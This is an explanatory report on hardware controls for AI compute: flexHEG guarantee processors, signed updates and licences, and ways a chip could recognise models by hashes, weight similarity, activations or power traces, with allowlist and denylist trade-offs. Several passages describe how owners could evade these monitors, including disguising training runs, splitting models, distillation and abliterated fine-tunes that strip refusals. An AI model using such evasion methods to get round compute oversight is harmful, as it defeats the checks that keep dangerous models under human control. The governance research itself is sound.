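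In the third approach, the developer declares the computation as a graph, a list of basic operations such as matrix multiplications and data transfers, with the blocks of memory that each one reads and writes. The guarantee processor then repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results with the accelerator's. If it repeats one calculation in 192 and the operator has falsified 1,000, the chance that it misses every false result is (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample or falsify the data the processor reads from memory. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify that data.

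Developers could declare the whole graph in advance (a static declaration) or each operation as it happens (a dynamic one). A static declaration allows the device to reject a job before it starts, but it suits only programs whose steps do not depend on the data. Mixture-of-experts models choose which weights to use for each token, so no fixed graph describes them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Rice's theorem also limits static analysis, because it proves that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for the simple programs that run on accelerators. A dynamic declaration avoids the problem by recording what the program did, though the device may discover a violation only after the job has begun.

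If an accelerator runs ten kernels a second and each takes 1 kB to describe, it produces 10 kB of records a second, or 864 MB in a day of constant use. A hundred thousand accelerators produce 1 GB a second, more than each device could store for long, so the devices would have to summarise the graph together. A home computer would not have this problem. The declaration would also identify the block of memory that holds the weights, which is needed to check the model. Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research concentrate on dynamic declarations, although they expect these to require a lot of work before they can be deployed.

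With a restricted programming framework, the device does not have to detect forbidden work. Developers can reach the accelerator only through approved functions, and the framework leaves out any that would allow such work. It could also require developers to state a model's size and number of layers, which would make some rules trivial to check. This approach avoids false alarms, but every developer has to adapt to the framework. Modifying an existing framework such as PyTorch would save effort but could carry over flaws in code that was not written with security in mind. The effect on home users would depend largely on whether existing programs for running models used the approved functions.

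### Who can change the rules

The rules on a FlexHEG device would need to change as AI does, but an owner who could change them could switch them off. The device would install an update only if at least k of n named parties had signed it. To check this, it would hash the new firmware, ignore repeated signatures and any from unknown signers, and verify the rest against the public keys it holds. It would accept the update once it had counted k valid signatures.

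The choice of k sets how many signers it takes to approve an update and how many it takes to block one, which is n − k + 1. With five signers and k = 3, any three can impose a rule or block one. With k = 5, every signer has a veto, and a thief would need to steal all five keys to issue an update. Different updates could have different thresholds, with fewer signatures needed to change a number in a settings file than to replace the rules completely. An update could also change the list of signers or the value of k for later updates.

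An owner could still refuse to install an unwelcome rule. This does not matter if the device only issues proof of what it did, because the proof shows which version of the rules it followed. To enforce the rules, Petrie and Aarne combine updates with operating licences. Each licence would state the oldest permitted version, and the device would stop if its version was older. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Isolated sites could receive licences through a data diode, which lets data in but not out.

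These powers could easily be abused. One safeguard is a baseline ruleset, a simple set of permissions that the device falls back on when its licence or rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any work on small groups of chips, or particular workloads that authorities had signed as safe, possibly including popular models. But the authorities could not force owners to replace the baseline, so a flaw in it might never be fixed, and they could not withdraw approval of a model that later proved dangerous.

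The device could also refuse certain future rules, such as one requiring it to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this, because someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine and write a permanent bottom layer of firmware without mistakes. They think the best protection for users is a device that only verifies and never forces an update. An owner might voluntarily bind such a device to a set of rules for a fixed time. That would protect a private user's freedom, but it would not stop someone who wanted to run a banned model.

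### What the device cannot know

Some limits would remain even if every component worked. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. This matters less for a rule about which weights may run than for a ban on misuse, because the rule about weights does not depend on the user's intent.

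If weights leave the flexHEG system unencrypted, their owner can fine-tune them on ordinary hardware or combine them with other weights. Open-weight models are outside the system from the start. A developer could also divide a large model into several networks that each look complete, and the device could not easily detect that the small model it was running was part of a larger one. Petrie and colleagues expect the division to reduce performance and suggest taking this into account when setting size limits.

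They also concede that flexHEGs could probably govern only the most computationally demanding AI. Determined people will always find some ungoverned chips, they write, and "imposing restrictions on small-scale computation is practically always largely futile". Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. The designers thus offer little support for using flexHEGs to control what one person runs at home.

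### What exists so far

The known funding is small compared with the task. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million of this, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest sums were for two companies, Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million). The University of Southern California was to receive $512,000 and TamperSec, which makes enclosures, $461,000. The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, records another $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for Saturn Data's work on prototypes.

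Petrie and Aarne estimated that a full version compatible with leading accelerators would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The grants listed above would total $4.6 million if paid in full, less than half the low end of the cost estimate.

The prototypes cover only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use, which could help classify workloads but does not control the data path. A team designing open, tamper-proof hardware that enforces policies locally reports in an undated PL Network directory entry that it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, but it gives no test results. TamperSec was recruiting engineers to design and prototype its enclosures, according to a post by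 jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas in 2025, a speaker presented tests of a GPU self-destruct mechanism built from off-the-shelf products. This could serve as a tamper response, but it is only one component of an enclosure.

Commercial products have advanced furthest on encryption. In early 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported only that Nvidia had suggested encrypting NVLink in its Blackwell generation. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Customers want this to protect their data and models. The machine has no independent guarantee processor, and the announcement does not cover rules about which models may run.

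Work on the guarantee processor itself is less advanced. In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEG-based verification as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Separate parts have been demonstrated, but not a complete working system. Ansari rated the related idea of several parties jointly approving a training run as speculative, with no prototype. In November 2026 *WADJET* presented an architecture, with experiments, for authorising whole jobs on accelerators built from FPGAs. This is close to one of the guarantee processor's tasks, though on much smaller hardware than a data-centre GPU.

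*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on a trusted processor on the chip. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic, and the operator would later have to produce data that matched the hashes. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything that reached the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. The paper cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

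A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the proposal was still "conceptual for now" in the June 2026 version of the paper. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also proposes a system that could in principle be built from off-the-shelf parts, with guards and inspectors to protect it. Both systems depend on controlling a building and its cables, so neither could replace a flexHEG device in a private home.

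## How a chip could tell which model it is running

A chip can enforce a rule about models only if it can recognise a model in the blocks of numbers it receives. Researchers have studied four kinds of evidence. An exact hash of the weights is the strictest and accepts only a perfect copy. Similarity tests compare two sets of weights and can trace an altered model to its parent. Other methods examine a running model's internal calculations or its answers. The loosest methods use only timing, memory use and power. Most of this research had another purpose, such as settling disputes about copied models or detecting secret training runs, so the accuracy figures come mainly from tests on model files, cloud services and data-centre GPUs, not from a chip that checks its owner's weights.

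### An exact hash of the weights

The usual way to hash a large file is to cut it into blocks, hash each block, and hash the list of results to get one short number for the whole file. Cutting the 15 GB model from the earlier examples into 4 MB blocks gives 3,750 hashes of 32 bytes each, which take up 120 kB. A developer or regulator would sign the final number, and the chip would repeat the calculation as the weights arrived. Several circuits could work on different blocks at once, and the chip could stop at the first mismatch. One ordinary processor core can hash very roughly 2 GB a second, so even without special circuits the check would add only seven or eight seconds to loading.

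Two different files will practically never have the same 256-bit hash, but any change to the weights produces a new hash, so a chip that checks hashes could fail to recognize a modified model. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) measured how much of a multilingual decision-making model survived fine-tuning. The weights moved by a distance of 6.34, about 0.4% of their overall size (norm) of 1,427. Yet only 6% to 7% of the individual weights in the three layers sampled kept exactly the same bits, compared with 81% in the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. A 4 MB block holds about two million 16-bit weights, so almost no block from the layers would still match.

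Quantisation rounds nearly every weight, so it changes every block. A regulator could also sign popular quantised files, but each of the many combinations of tools and settings gives a different file. Merging combines the weights of several models into new weights that match none of the originals.

Even unaltered weights can arrive in a different order. A model too big for one card has to be split across several. If each card receives whole layers, it can still check its blocks against the signed list, but many programs divide individual matrices between cards, and then the blocks no longer match. Changing the file format can have the same effect. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the converter for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, rearranges some rows in Llama-family models. A hash check would need either one standard layout or a signed hash for each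 layout.

The chip also has to identify which data to hash. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference*, a forum post, reports that low-level performance events are enough to work out where a GPU keeps the different parts of a running model. That might let a chip find the weights without trusting the host program. The check would have to cover everything the kernels read as weights, because a user can load a low-rank adapter alongside an approved model, which changes the model's behaviour without changing the hash of its original weights.

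### Tracing a model to its parent

Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but only slightly. A common measure of similarity between two sets of weights *a* and *b* is their cosine,

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A change of 0.4% leaves the cosine above 0.9999. Two models that started training from different random numbers score near 0, even if they have the same design and learned from the same data.

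*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models were trained independently. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units. Reordering them, along with their connections, does not change the model's output, and ordinary training favours no particular order. If two models are unrelated, a copy of the first with its units shuffled should resemble the second as closely as the original does. If one descends from the other, their units still line up, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The test makes many shuffled copies of the first model and reports the fraction, counting the original, that resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does. With 999 copies, the smallest possible result is 1 in 1,000. The paper also describes a second method that can give smaller values without thousands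 of comparisons. It matches each row of one model's weight matrix with the closest row in the other's and measures how nearly the matches follow the original order.

Tests on the full weights of 21 models with the Llama 2 design, which make 210 pairs, identified all 69 related pairs. One of these pairs included Llemma, which its developers had trained on 750 billion further tokens, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

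Reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another, which runs both models on the same inputs and matches their units by how they respond. It also works between models of different designs, and could show, for example, which Llama 3.1 8B layers Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. On 141 unrelated pairs of models, the probabilities it gave were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as a valid test's should be, but the researchers could not prove that they are exact.

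*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test meant to be similarly robust without running the models. It looks for a pattern that training leaves in the products of certain weight matrices. On small networks and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the test scored every fine-tuned, pruned or quantised descendant above every independent model. Descendants also scored above all distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's output without copying its weights. Changes that hide a model's origin without affecting its output did not alter the score, but they weakened or defeated simpler comparisons. On GPT-2, the test ran 76 times faster than the nearest robust alternative. In a case study with larger models, it correctly classified ten public Llama 2 checkpoints, three related and seven unrelated.

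A chip may not need to read every weight to identify a model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool downloads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model and takes about two minutes on a laptop, with no GPU. For each type of matrix in each layer, it reads 32 short runs of weights from fixed positions, so that samples from two models of the same shape can be compared. It combines the cosine similarity between the two models' samples with three other measurements, such as how widely the weights in each layer vary. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the 16-bit original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

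The researchers tested 15 models with documented origins against eight possible parents. Of these pairs, 13 were related and 107 were not. The tool identified all 13 related pairs and raised no false alarms. Because merging is roughly a weighted average of the parents, the tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed. For one merged model, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

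Zero false matches in 107 comparisons is still compatible with an actual false-match rate of almost 3%. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts about 2.9 million repositories, and even a rate of 0.1% would wrongly link about 2,900 of them to a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed one, so the tool gives no verdict when its estimated probability is between 50% and 90%, but a chip would have to either run the model or refuse it.

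Showing that two models are related does not establish which came first, and a rule against a dangerous fine-tuned model should not also stop its harmless parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) infers the order by comparing both models with other members of the same family, known as witnesses. When the researchers quantised every model in three families to 8 bits, the method found all three original models and the right direction for all 37 parent-child links. With a single witness, its accuracy fell to between 93% and 97%. For merges of two descendants, it usually placed the merge after the shared ancestor, but the experiment did not identify the merged models.

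None of these weight tests can detect distillation, because a distilled model has its own weights. Someone could therefore evade a rule meant to block certain capabilities by training a new model on the banned model's answers, though this would take far more work than editing a file.

### Activations and outputs

REEF, a widely used method, feeds the same inputs to two models and compares their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. Bin Adil and Aamir consider REEF the most robust published approach, but it requires running both models on a GPU. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares attention patterns, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier token.

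The AttnDiff paper reports tests on FuseLLM-7B, which was built by training Llama 2 7B to imitate the combined predictions of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. The cosine similarity between FuseLLM's weights and those of the three models was 0.9997, 0.02 and 0.00, in that order. AttnDiff's similarity scores were 0.996, 0.80 and 0.79, and REEF's were 1.00, 0.67 and 0.62. Activation methods can therefore detect influences that a comparison of weights misses. However, the strength of a score of 0.79 as evidence depends on how high unrelated models score, and models trained on similar data can come to behave alike.

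Someone who uses a model over the internet has only its outputs as evidence of which model it is. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by their biases when they try to choose at random. When asked for a random number or a coin flip, each model favours different answers, so the distribution of many one-token answers serves as a fingerprint. The study cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama services tested gave answers that deviated from those of the original weights, though the cause can be innocent, such as quantisation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on outputs or style are often unreliable when a provider substitutes another model under realistic conditions.

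A model's output depends slightly on the hardware and software running it. An A100 and an H100 running the same model produce slightly different scores for the next token because they round intermediate results differently. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a classifier can identify, from questions and answers alone, which type of GPU and which software produced the answers. An output fingerprint recorded on one card may therefore not match perfectly on another.

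Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are predictable. A checker with the right information about how a computation ran could reproduce it bit for bit, and a software emulator could do this for several Nvidia GPUs without the same hardware. An exact match would be strong evidence that the declared model produced the output. The checker needs the model's weights and has to repeat the computation, so this method can confirm a declared model but cannot identify an undeclared one.

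A graphics card can't easily test the model it is running by sending it prompts, because the host program prepares the input and chooses the tokens. To run such a test, the card would need its own copy of that software and the input format for that particular model.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Policy papers often cite 95% accuracy for recognising AI work from outside signals. Ansari reports this as the accuracy of "identifying AI training" across ten model architectures in cooperative cloud environments. Ansari's source, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), instead describes it as the accuracy of distinguishing AI workloads across ten architectures, and warns that the result may not carry over to the largest models in commercial use. It cites *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), which had a different purpose.

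Weiss and colleagues used records from MIT's SuperCloud computing cluster, with seven readings per GPU, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), researchers created the dataset by running 3,430 jobs themselves and labelling each with the network involved. The jobs covered ten types of network in 26 variants, including image classifiers and the language model BERT. Every labelled job was a training job, so the data could not be used to test whether a classifier can distinguish training from inference or from other computing. The 95% figure is how often a program named the right network from a short list of known ones, when nobody was trying to disguise the jobs.

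Weiss and colleagues split the recordings at random into training and test sets. Some jobs used several GPUs, so near-identical recordings of one job could end up in both sets, which would tend to raise the score. In earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues, accuracy reached at most 93% and was generally lowest for the first minute of a job. They suggest this is because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. That could make it hard to identify a model as it loads.

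### Spotting training and naming a model

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides better evidence on training. It used nine measurements taken once a second through Nvidia's standard monitoring interface, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host. The data covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. With 30-second samples, a card doing other work for an hour would set off three or four false alarms if the errors were evenly spread.

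In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on the GPU's own readings, which an operator can fake. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. Five seconds of data were enough for a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The study used 17 language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. The classifier could handle new models because it relied on features that models share, but those features don't help identify which model is running.

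Training is easy to spot because it includes steps that inference does not. After a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text, a backward pass calculates how to adjust every weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token as the forward pass alone. Updating the weights then causes a distinctive dip in the power trace. An operator can spread these steps out or hide them among other tasks, but cannot train the model without them.

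Identifying the exact model is harder. Timing, power and memory use depend mostly on the sequence of operations and the size of the matrices. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 perform the same operations on matrices of the same size, and only their weights differ. Any model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits each. Ma and Forzani's simulated throttles likewise affected three different language models almost identically. The signals do contain some information about the weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that have recovered network designs and even weights from them. But those attacks were meant to steal a model, not to pick it out from millions of others.

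The results for identifying models are correspondingly weaker. sept-usc's *Wave*, published with its code in 2026, reads detailed counters for each kernel and ran on the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. That is 13 to 54 times slower, so a card that normally produces 67 tokens a second would produce between one and five. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack in which a spy program on the same cloud machine as its victim uses delays in memory management to identify the language model being loaded. Its classifier was right 72% of the time when tested across different cloud providers. The classifier recognises a model's architecture, so it presumably could not tell a fine-tuned copy from the original.

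### Measuring a GPU that nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what an outsider could learn if both the computer and its GPU might report false information. The outsider sends the GPU puzzles at intervals and times the replies, which come late if the GPU is busy with something else. The paper tests four kinds of puzzle.

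| Measurement | What the GPU has to do | What a late reply suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search by trial and error for an input whose hash falls below a target | Other work is competing for memory and general-purpose cores |
| Verifiable delay function | Compute a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the last | Other work is using the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices on the tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI work | Other work, probably AI, is using the tensor cores |
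| Memory residency | Hash random data that should fill most of the card's memory | Something else has pushed the data out of the card's memory |

The researchers ran the first two tests mainly on a T4, an older data-centre GPU, and the others on an H100. Language models running at the same time delayed the replies, and larger models generally delayed them more. The residency test gave the clearest signal. The researchers filled 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data and asked for a hash of it at unpredictable times. When the data had been moved to the host computer's memory, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model could not fit in the H100's memory alongside the data, so the test detected it.

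These measurements can show roughly how busy a card is and which of its circuits are in use. They cannot identify the model or show whether the work is permitted. They also do not rule out small models, since the 15 GB model would fit beside the random data on an 80 GB card without displacing it. Monfared and colleagues did not measure false positives or false negatives, and they left the choice of thresholds to later work. They describe the results as statistical indicators, not proof.

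These tests would also be awkward to run on a home computer. The three continuous puzzles used extra power and noticeably slowed the legitimate model. The residency test barely affected speed but took up most of the memory. Filling the same share of an RTX 5080's memory would leave about 4 GB of its 16 GB free, too little to run most models, approved or not.

### What could run while a model loads

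A hash is the easiest check to build into loading. Firmware or an interlock could hash the weights as they crossed the PCIe connection and compare the result with a signed list of hashes stored on the card. The chip would then have to stop the host from overwriting the checked memory, or the host could change the weights after the check.

A similarity test on sampled weights also looks feasible. Bin Adil and Aamir sample at most 2% of a model file, and each stored fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB. Their reference set of 37 original models is 57 MB, small enough for a chip to store. But their tool reads a model file with names and shapes attached, whereas the card has only unlabelled blocks of memory. The declared computation graph that Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG devices would supply some of the missing information, but it comes from the owner, so the device would have to verify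 it.

Methods based on activations, outputs or power can identify a model only once it is running. The chip could still stop the model after a few seconds or a few hundred tokens. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test has this limit because it uses activations. A detector based on the card's own readings would need more protection than current cards provide. The protections Rahman and Tajdari list are a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed readings that nobody can replay, and secure boot for the monitoring software. With an external power probe, the card need not be trusted, but an inspector needs access to the machine.

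Classifiers can be much less accurate when a chip's owner tries to evade them. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, and two teams have since done so for training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, always testing the classifier on a family left out of its training data. Average accuracy was 95.2% against evaders with no inside knowledge, but only 43% to 87% against those who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguising training almost never worked on several GPUs, but was easier on a single GPU, the usual setup at home. Gargiulo and Kulp detected three of four disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which hid small updates among a lot of inference, evaded detection in 12% to 52% of cases until they added a rule aimed at it. All four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

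The equivalent evidence for identifying a specific model is weaker. Zhu and colleagues' activation test and Thakur and Khoury's score both withstood the disguises tested, but researchers chose those disguises, not owners with a model they wanted to run. Bin Adil and Aamir cite work in which attackers defeated fingerprints that others had believed robust, and they do not claim that their own tool can withstand a determined adversary.

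## Approved lists and banned lists

A chip that can recognise a model still needs a rule for whether to run it. An allowlist lets the chip run only models that an authority has approved, while a denylist lets it run any model except those that an authority has banned. The rules differ in how they treat weights that no authority has examined, which would be most of the weights people can download. There appears to be no complete design for either rule on a graphics card, but signed hashes, stored public keys and similarity tests are enough to work out how each would operate.

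### Checking an approval

The authority could be a regulator, a chipmaker or a group of governments. An allowlist would work roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the authority the finished weights, and the authority tests the model for whatever it considers dangerous.
2. If the model passes, the authority cuts the weight files into blocks and hashes each one. It puts the hashes in a manifest, a short file that also gives the model's name, the layout of the weights, an expiry date and any conditions on use.
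3. The authority signs the manifest and publishes it, and users download it along with the weights.
4. When a program loads the model, the chip's firmware or guarantee processor checks the signature against a public key stored in the chip, then checks the expiry date.
5. The chip hashes each block of weights as it arrives. If every block matches, it locks that memory against changes and lets the kernels start. At the first mismatch it stops.

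The approval comes with the model, so the chip needs to store only the authority's public key, not a list. A computer with no internet connection could therefore run a model approved the day before. The user has an incentive to supply the manifest, which is small. The block hashes for the 15 GB model from the earlier examples take up 120 kB.

Companies already do something similar in software. Nvidia describes a process in which a developer signs a model with a private key and the recipient verifies it with a public certificate. Verification fails if anyone has altered the model since it was signed. The recipient wants this check to work because it protects against tampered files. The signature also identifies the model's publisher, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

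Withdrawing an approval is harder than granting one, because a signature stays valid and the authority cannot delete manifests from people's computers. One solution is to let approvals expire, so that users need a new manifest every few months. The chip would then need a reliable clock, a withdrawn model could keep running until its last manifest expired, and anyone who stayed offline would gradually lose access to approved models too. The other solution is to send chips a list of withdrawn approvals, which amounts to adding a denylist.

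### Comparing a model with a list of bans

A ban cannot travel with the model, because nobody would attach one to a file they wanted to run. The chip therefore needs its own list:

1. The authority finds a model it wants to ban and computes a fingerprint, either an exact hash or a sample of the weights for a similarity test.
2. It adds the fingerprint to the list, raises the list's version number and signs the new version.
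3. The owner's computer downloads the list. The chip checks the signature and rejects any version older than the one it has.
4. When a program loads a model, the chip computes the same kind of fingerprint from the incoming weights and compares it with every entry.
5. If any entry matches closely enough, the chip refuses to run the model.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *share ai safety ideas both crazy and not 2* proposes that GPU makers provide updatable blacklists of bad models, with whitelists as a fallback if there are too many to list.

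A list of ten thousand 32-byte hashes would take up only 320 kB, but a user could change a single weight in seconds, which would change the model's hash. Bin Adil and Aamir's sampled fingerprints survive quantisation, but at 1.5 MB each, ten thousand of them would take up 15 GB, as much as the example model itself. The chip could read them from the computer's disk if it checked their signature, or the authority could use smaller samples and accept more mistakes.

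A denylist is only useful if it is current. An owner who wanted to run a banned model could avoid updating the list, unless an expiring licence required a recent version, as in the flexHEG design. A denylist would then depend on regular renewal, as an allowlist with expiring approvals does. Even so, a new model would run freely until the authority had noticed it, tested it and got the new list onto people's chips. If testing took two weeks and licences lasted three months, some chips could keep running the model for three and a half months after the authority noticed it.

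### Six programs under both rules

The table applies each rule to six things someone might run on a home graphics card, assuming that the allowlist uses exact hashes, the denylist uses a similarity test and neither has exemptions.

| Program | Would it run under an allowlist? | Would it run under a denylist? |
|---|---|---|
| New open-weight release | Not until an authority tests and signs it | Yes, until an authority bans it |
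| Hobbyist's fine-tune | No, because almost every hash has changed | Yes, unless it is too similar to a banned model |
| Quantised copy | Only if an authority signed that exact file | Yes, unless the original is on the list |
| Network trained from scratch | No, and the training would not run either | Yes |
| Physics simulation | No | Yes |
| Game | No | Yes |

Quantised copies matter most at home, because few people have enough memory for the originals. The people who make these copies are often not the model's developers. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* list showed about 14,000 downloads for flint, a 40-billion-parameter model, and 178,000 for a version that Unsloth had converted to GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. An allowlist that covered only the developer's files would block the version that most people use. The authority could instead approve the conversion program. The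 program would run inside a trusted execution environment, check that its input was an approved model and sign the output, so nobody would need to test the copy separately.

Fine-tunes are the hardest case for both rules. The same list included several models labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone had removed the original model's training to refuse certain requests. One, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, had 1.73 million downloads. An allowlist would block it, along with every harmless fine-tune that nobody had submitted for approval.

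A denylist would have trouble banning a fine-tuned model without also banning its harmless parent. In the earlier examples, a fine-tune had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 with its parent, while a 4-bit copy of a model scored only 0.998 against the original. These figures come from different models and measures, but they suggest that a fine-tune is more similar to its parent than to a quantised copy of itself. If so, no single threshold could catch the copy and spare the parent. The chip might do better by subtracting the parent's weights and comparing what remained, but it would also need a fingerprint of the parent.

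A network trained from scratch never matches a manifest, because its weights change at every step of training. An allowlist would have to exempt training altogether or require a separate licence for each run. Licensing each run might be reasonable for a data centre, but not for a student training a small image classifier.

An allowlist that refused everything except approved models would block simulations and games, and games are why most people buy a graphics card. It would therefore need to tell AI from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's power-probe classifier sometimes got this wrong, even though it did not have to sort every program on a home computer. The boundary is also blurred, because many games use Nvidia's DLSS, a neural network that sharpens the picture, and some simulations use neural networks to replace slow calculations. Any exemption for other work would give people a reason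 to disguise a model as a simulation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign commonly run simulations too, but a researcher who edits the code every day would never have a signed version.

### How many approvals an allowlist would need

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. It had 2.96 million at the end of August, according to baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), which summarises the company's own analysis for January to August. The site therefore gained about 233,000 models in roughly 58 days, or about 4,000 a day.

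Suppose one person could approve a model in an hour. At 1,800 working hours a year, approving the existing models would take that person about 1,770 years. Keeping up with new ones would take 500 people working eight hours a day, every day of the week. Testing for dangerous capabilities would take far longer than an hour. There would also be more manifests than models, because one entry on the site often contains several files with different levels of quantisation.

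Most of those models have few users, so the authority could concentrate on the important ones. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of notable open-weight models, listed 817 from 270 organisations in September 2026. Testing each for a full week would take one person about 18 years, or a team of 18 about a year, which a government could afford. But people also run many variants of these models. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the news site 凤凰网 about Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone. An allowlist of the 817 originals would cover the main releases but leave out almost everything hobbyists have made from them.

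A denylist needs far fewer entries, but someone still has to find the models that belong on it. The authority would have to either screen the 4,000 new models that arrive each day or wait for reports of harm, and people who use a model for something forbidden are unlikely to report it.

### Wrongful refusals

Take another hypothetical case. People load models onto governed chips one million times a day, and the check wrongly refuses 0.1% of permitted loads. That makes

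1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 wrongful refusals a day,

or 365,000 a year. If 100 of the million loads involved a banned model and the chip caught every one, only 100 of the 1,100 daily refusals, about 9%, would be correct. Someone whose chip refused a model would usually have done nothing wrong.

With a denylist, it is also harder than it looks to keep the error rate at 0.1%, because the chip compares each model with every entry. If each comparison had a 0.1% chance of a false match and the errors were independent, a list of 1,000 banned models would wrongly block a permitted model with probability

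1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The true figure would be lower than 63% because real errors would not be independent. A model that resembles one member of a family probably resembles the others. Getting back to 0.1% per load would require each comparison to be wrong only about once in a million times, and Bin Adil and Aamir's 107 comparisons are far too few to establish a rate that low.

An allowlist based on exact hashes would almost never accept an unapproved model by mistake, but it would refuse an approved one if the download was damaged, the file format was unsigned or the manifest had expired. The user could fix some of these problems by downloading the file again. For the rest, a home user would need someone to appeal to, and an offline chip would keep refusing the model until it received a new signature. An override button would let honest users run approved models that had been refused, but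 it would also let anyone run unapproved ones.

### Certificates modelled on the web

A forum post from 2026, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes an allowlist based on the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. A GPU would refuse to load a model's weights without a certificate showing that the model met a safety standard. The author is worried about cyberattacks. Companies such as Anthropic can monitor how people use the models on their own servers, but nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private machine. Most of the best open-weight models also come from China, so they do not go through the US government reviews that some American models have faced.

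The author suggests putting the check in CUDA, because new GPUs need recent versions of it. CUDA's closed source made it impractical for the proof of concept, so the author built that with SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment for virtual machines on server processors. The prototype may show how software could verify a certificate in a protected environment, but it does not show a GPU blocking a model. The author considers the technical side less uncertain than the economics, and asks why Nvidia would add a feature that limits what its customers can run.

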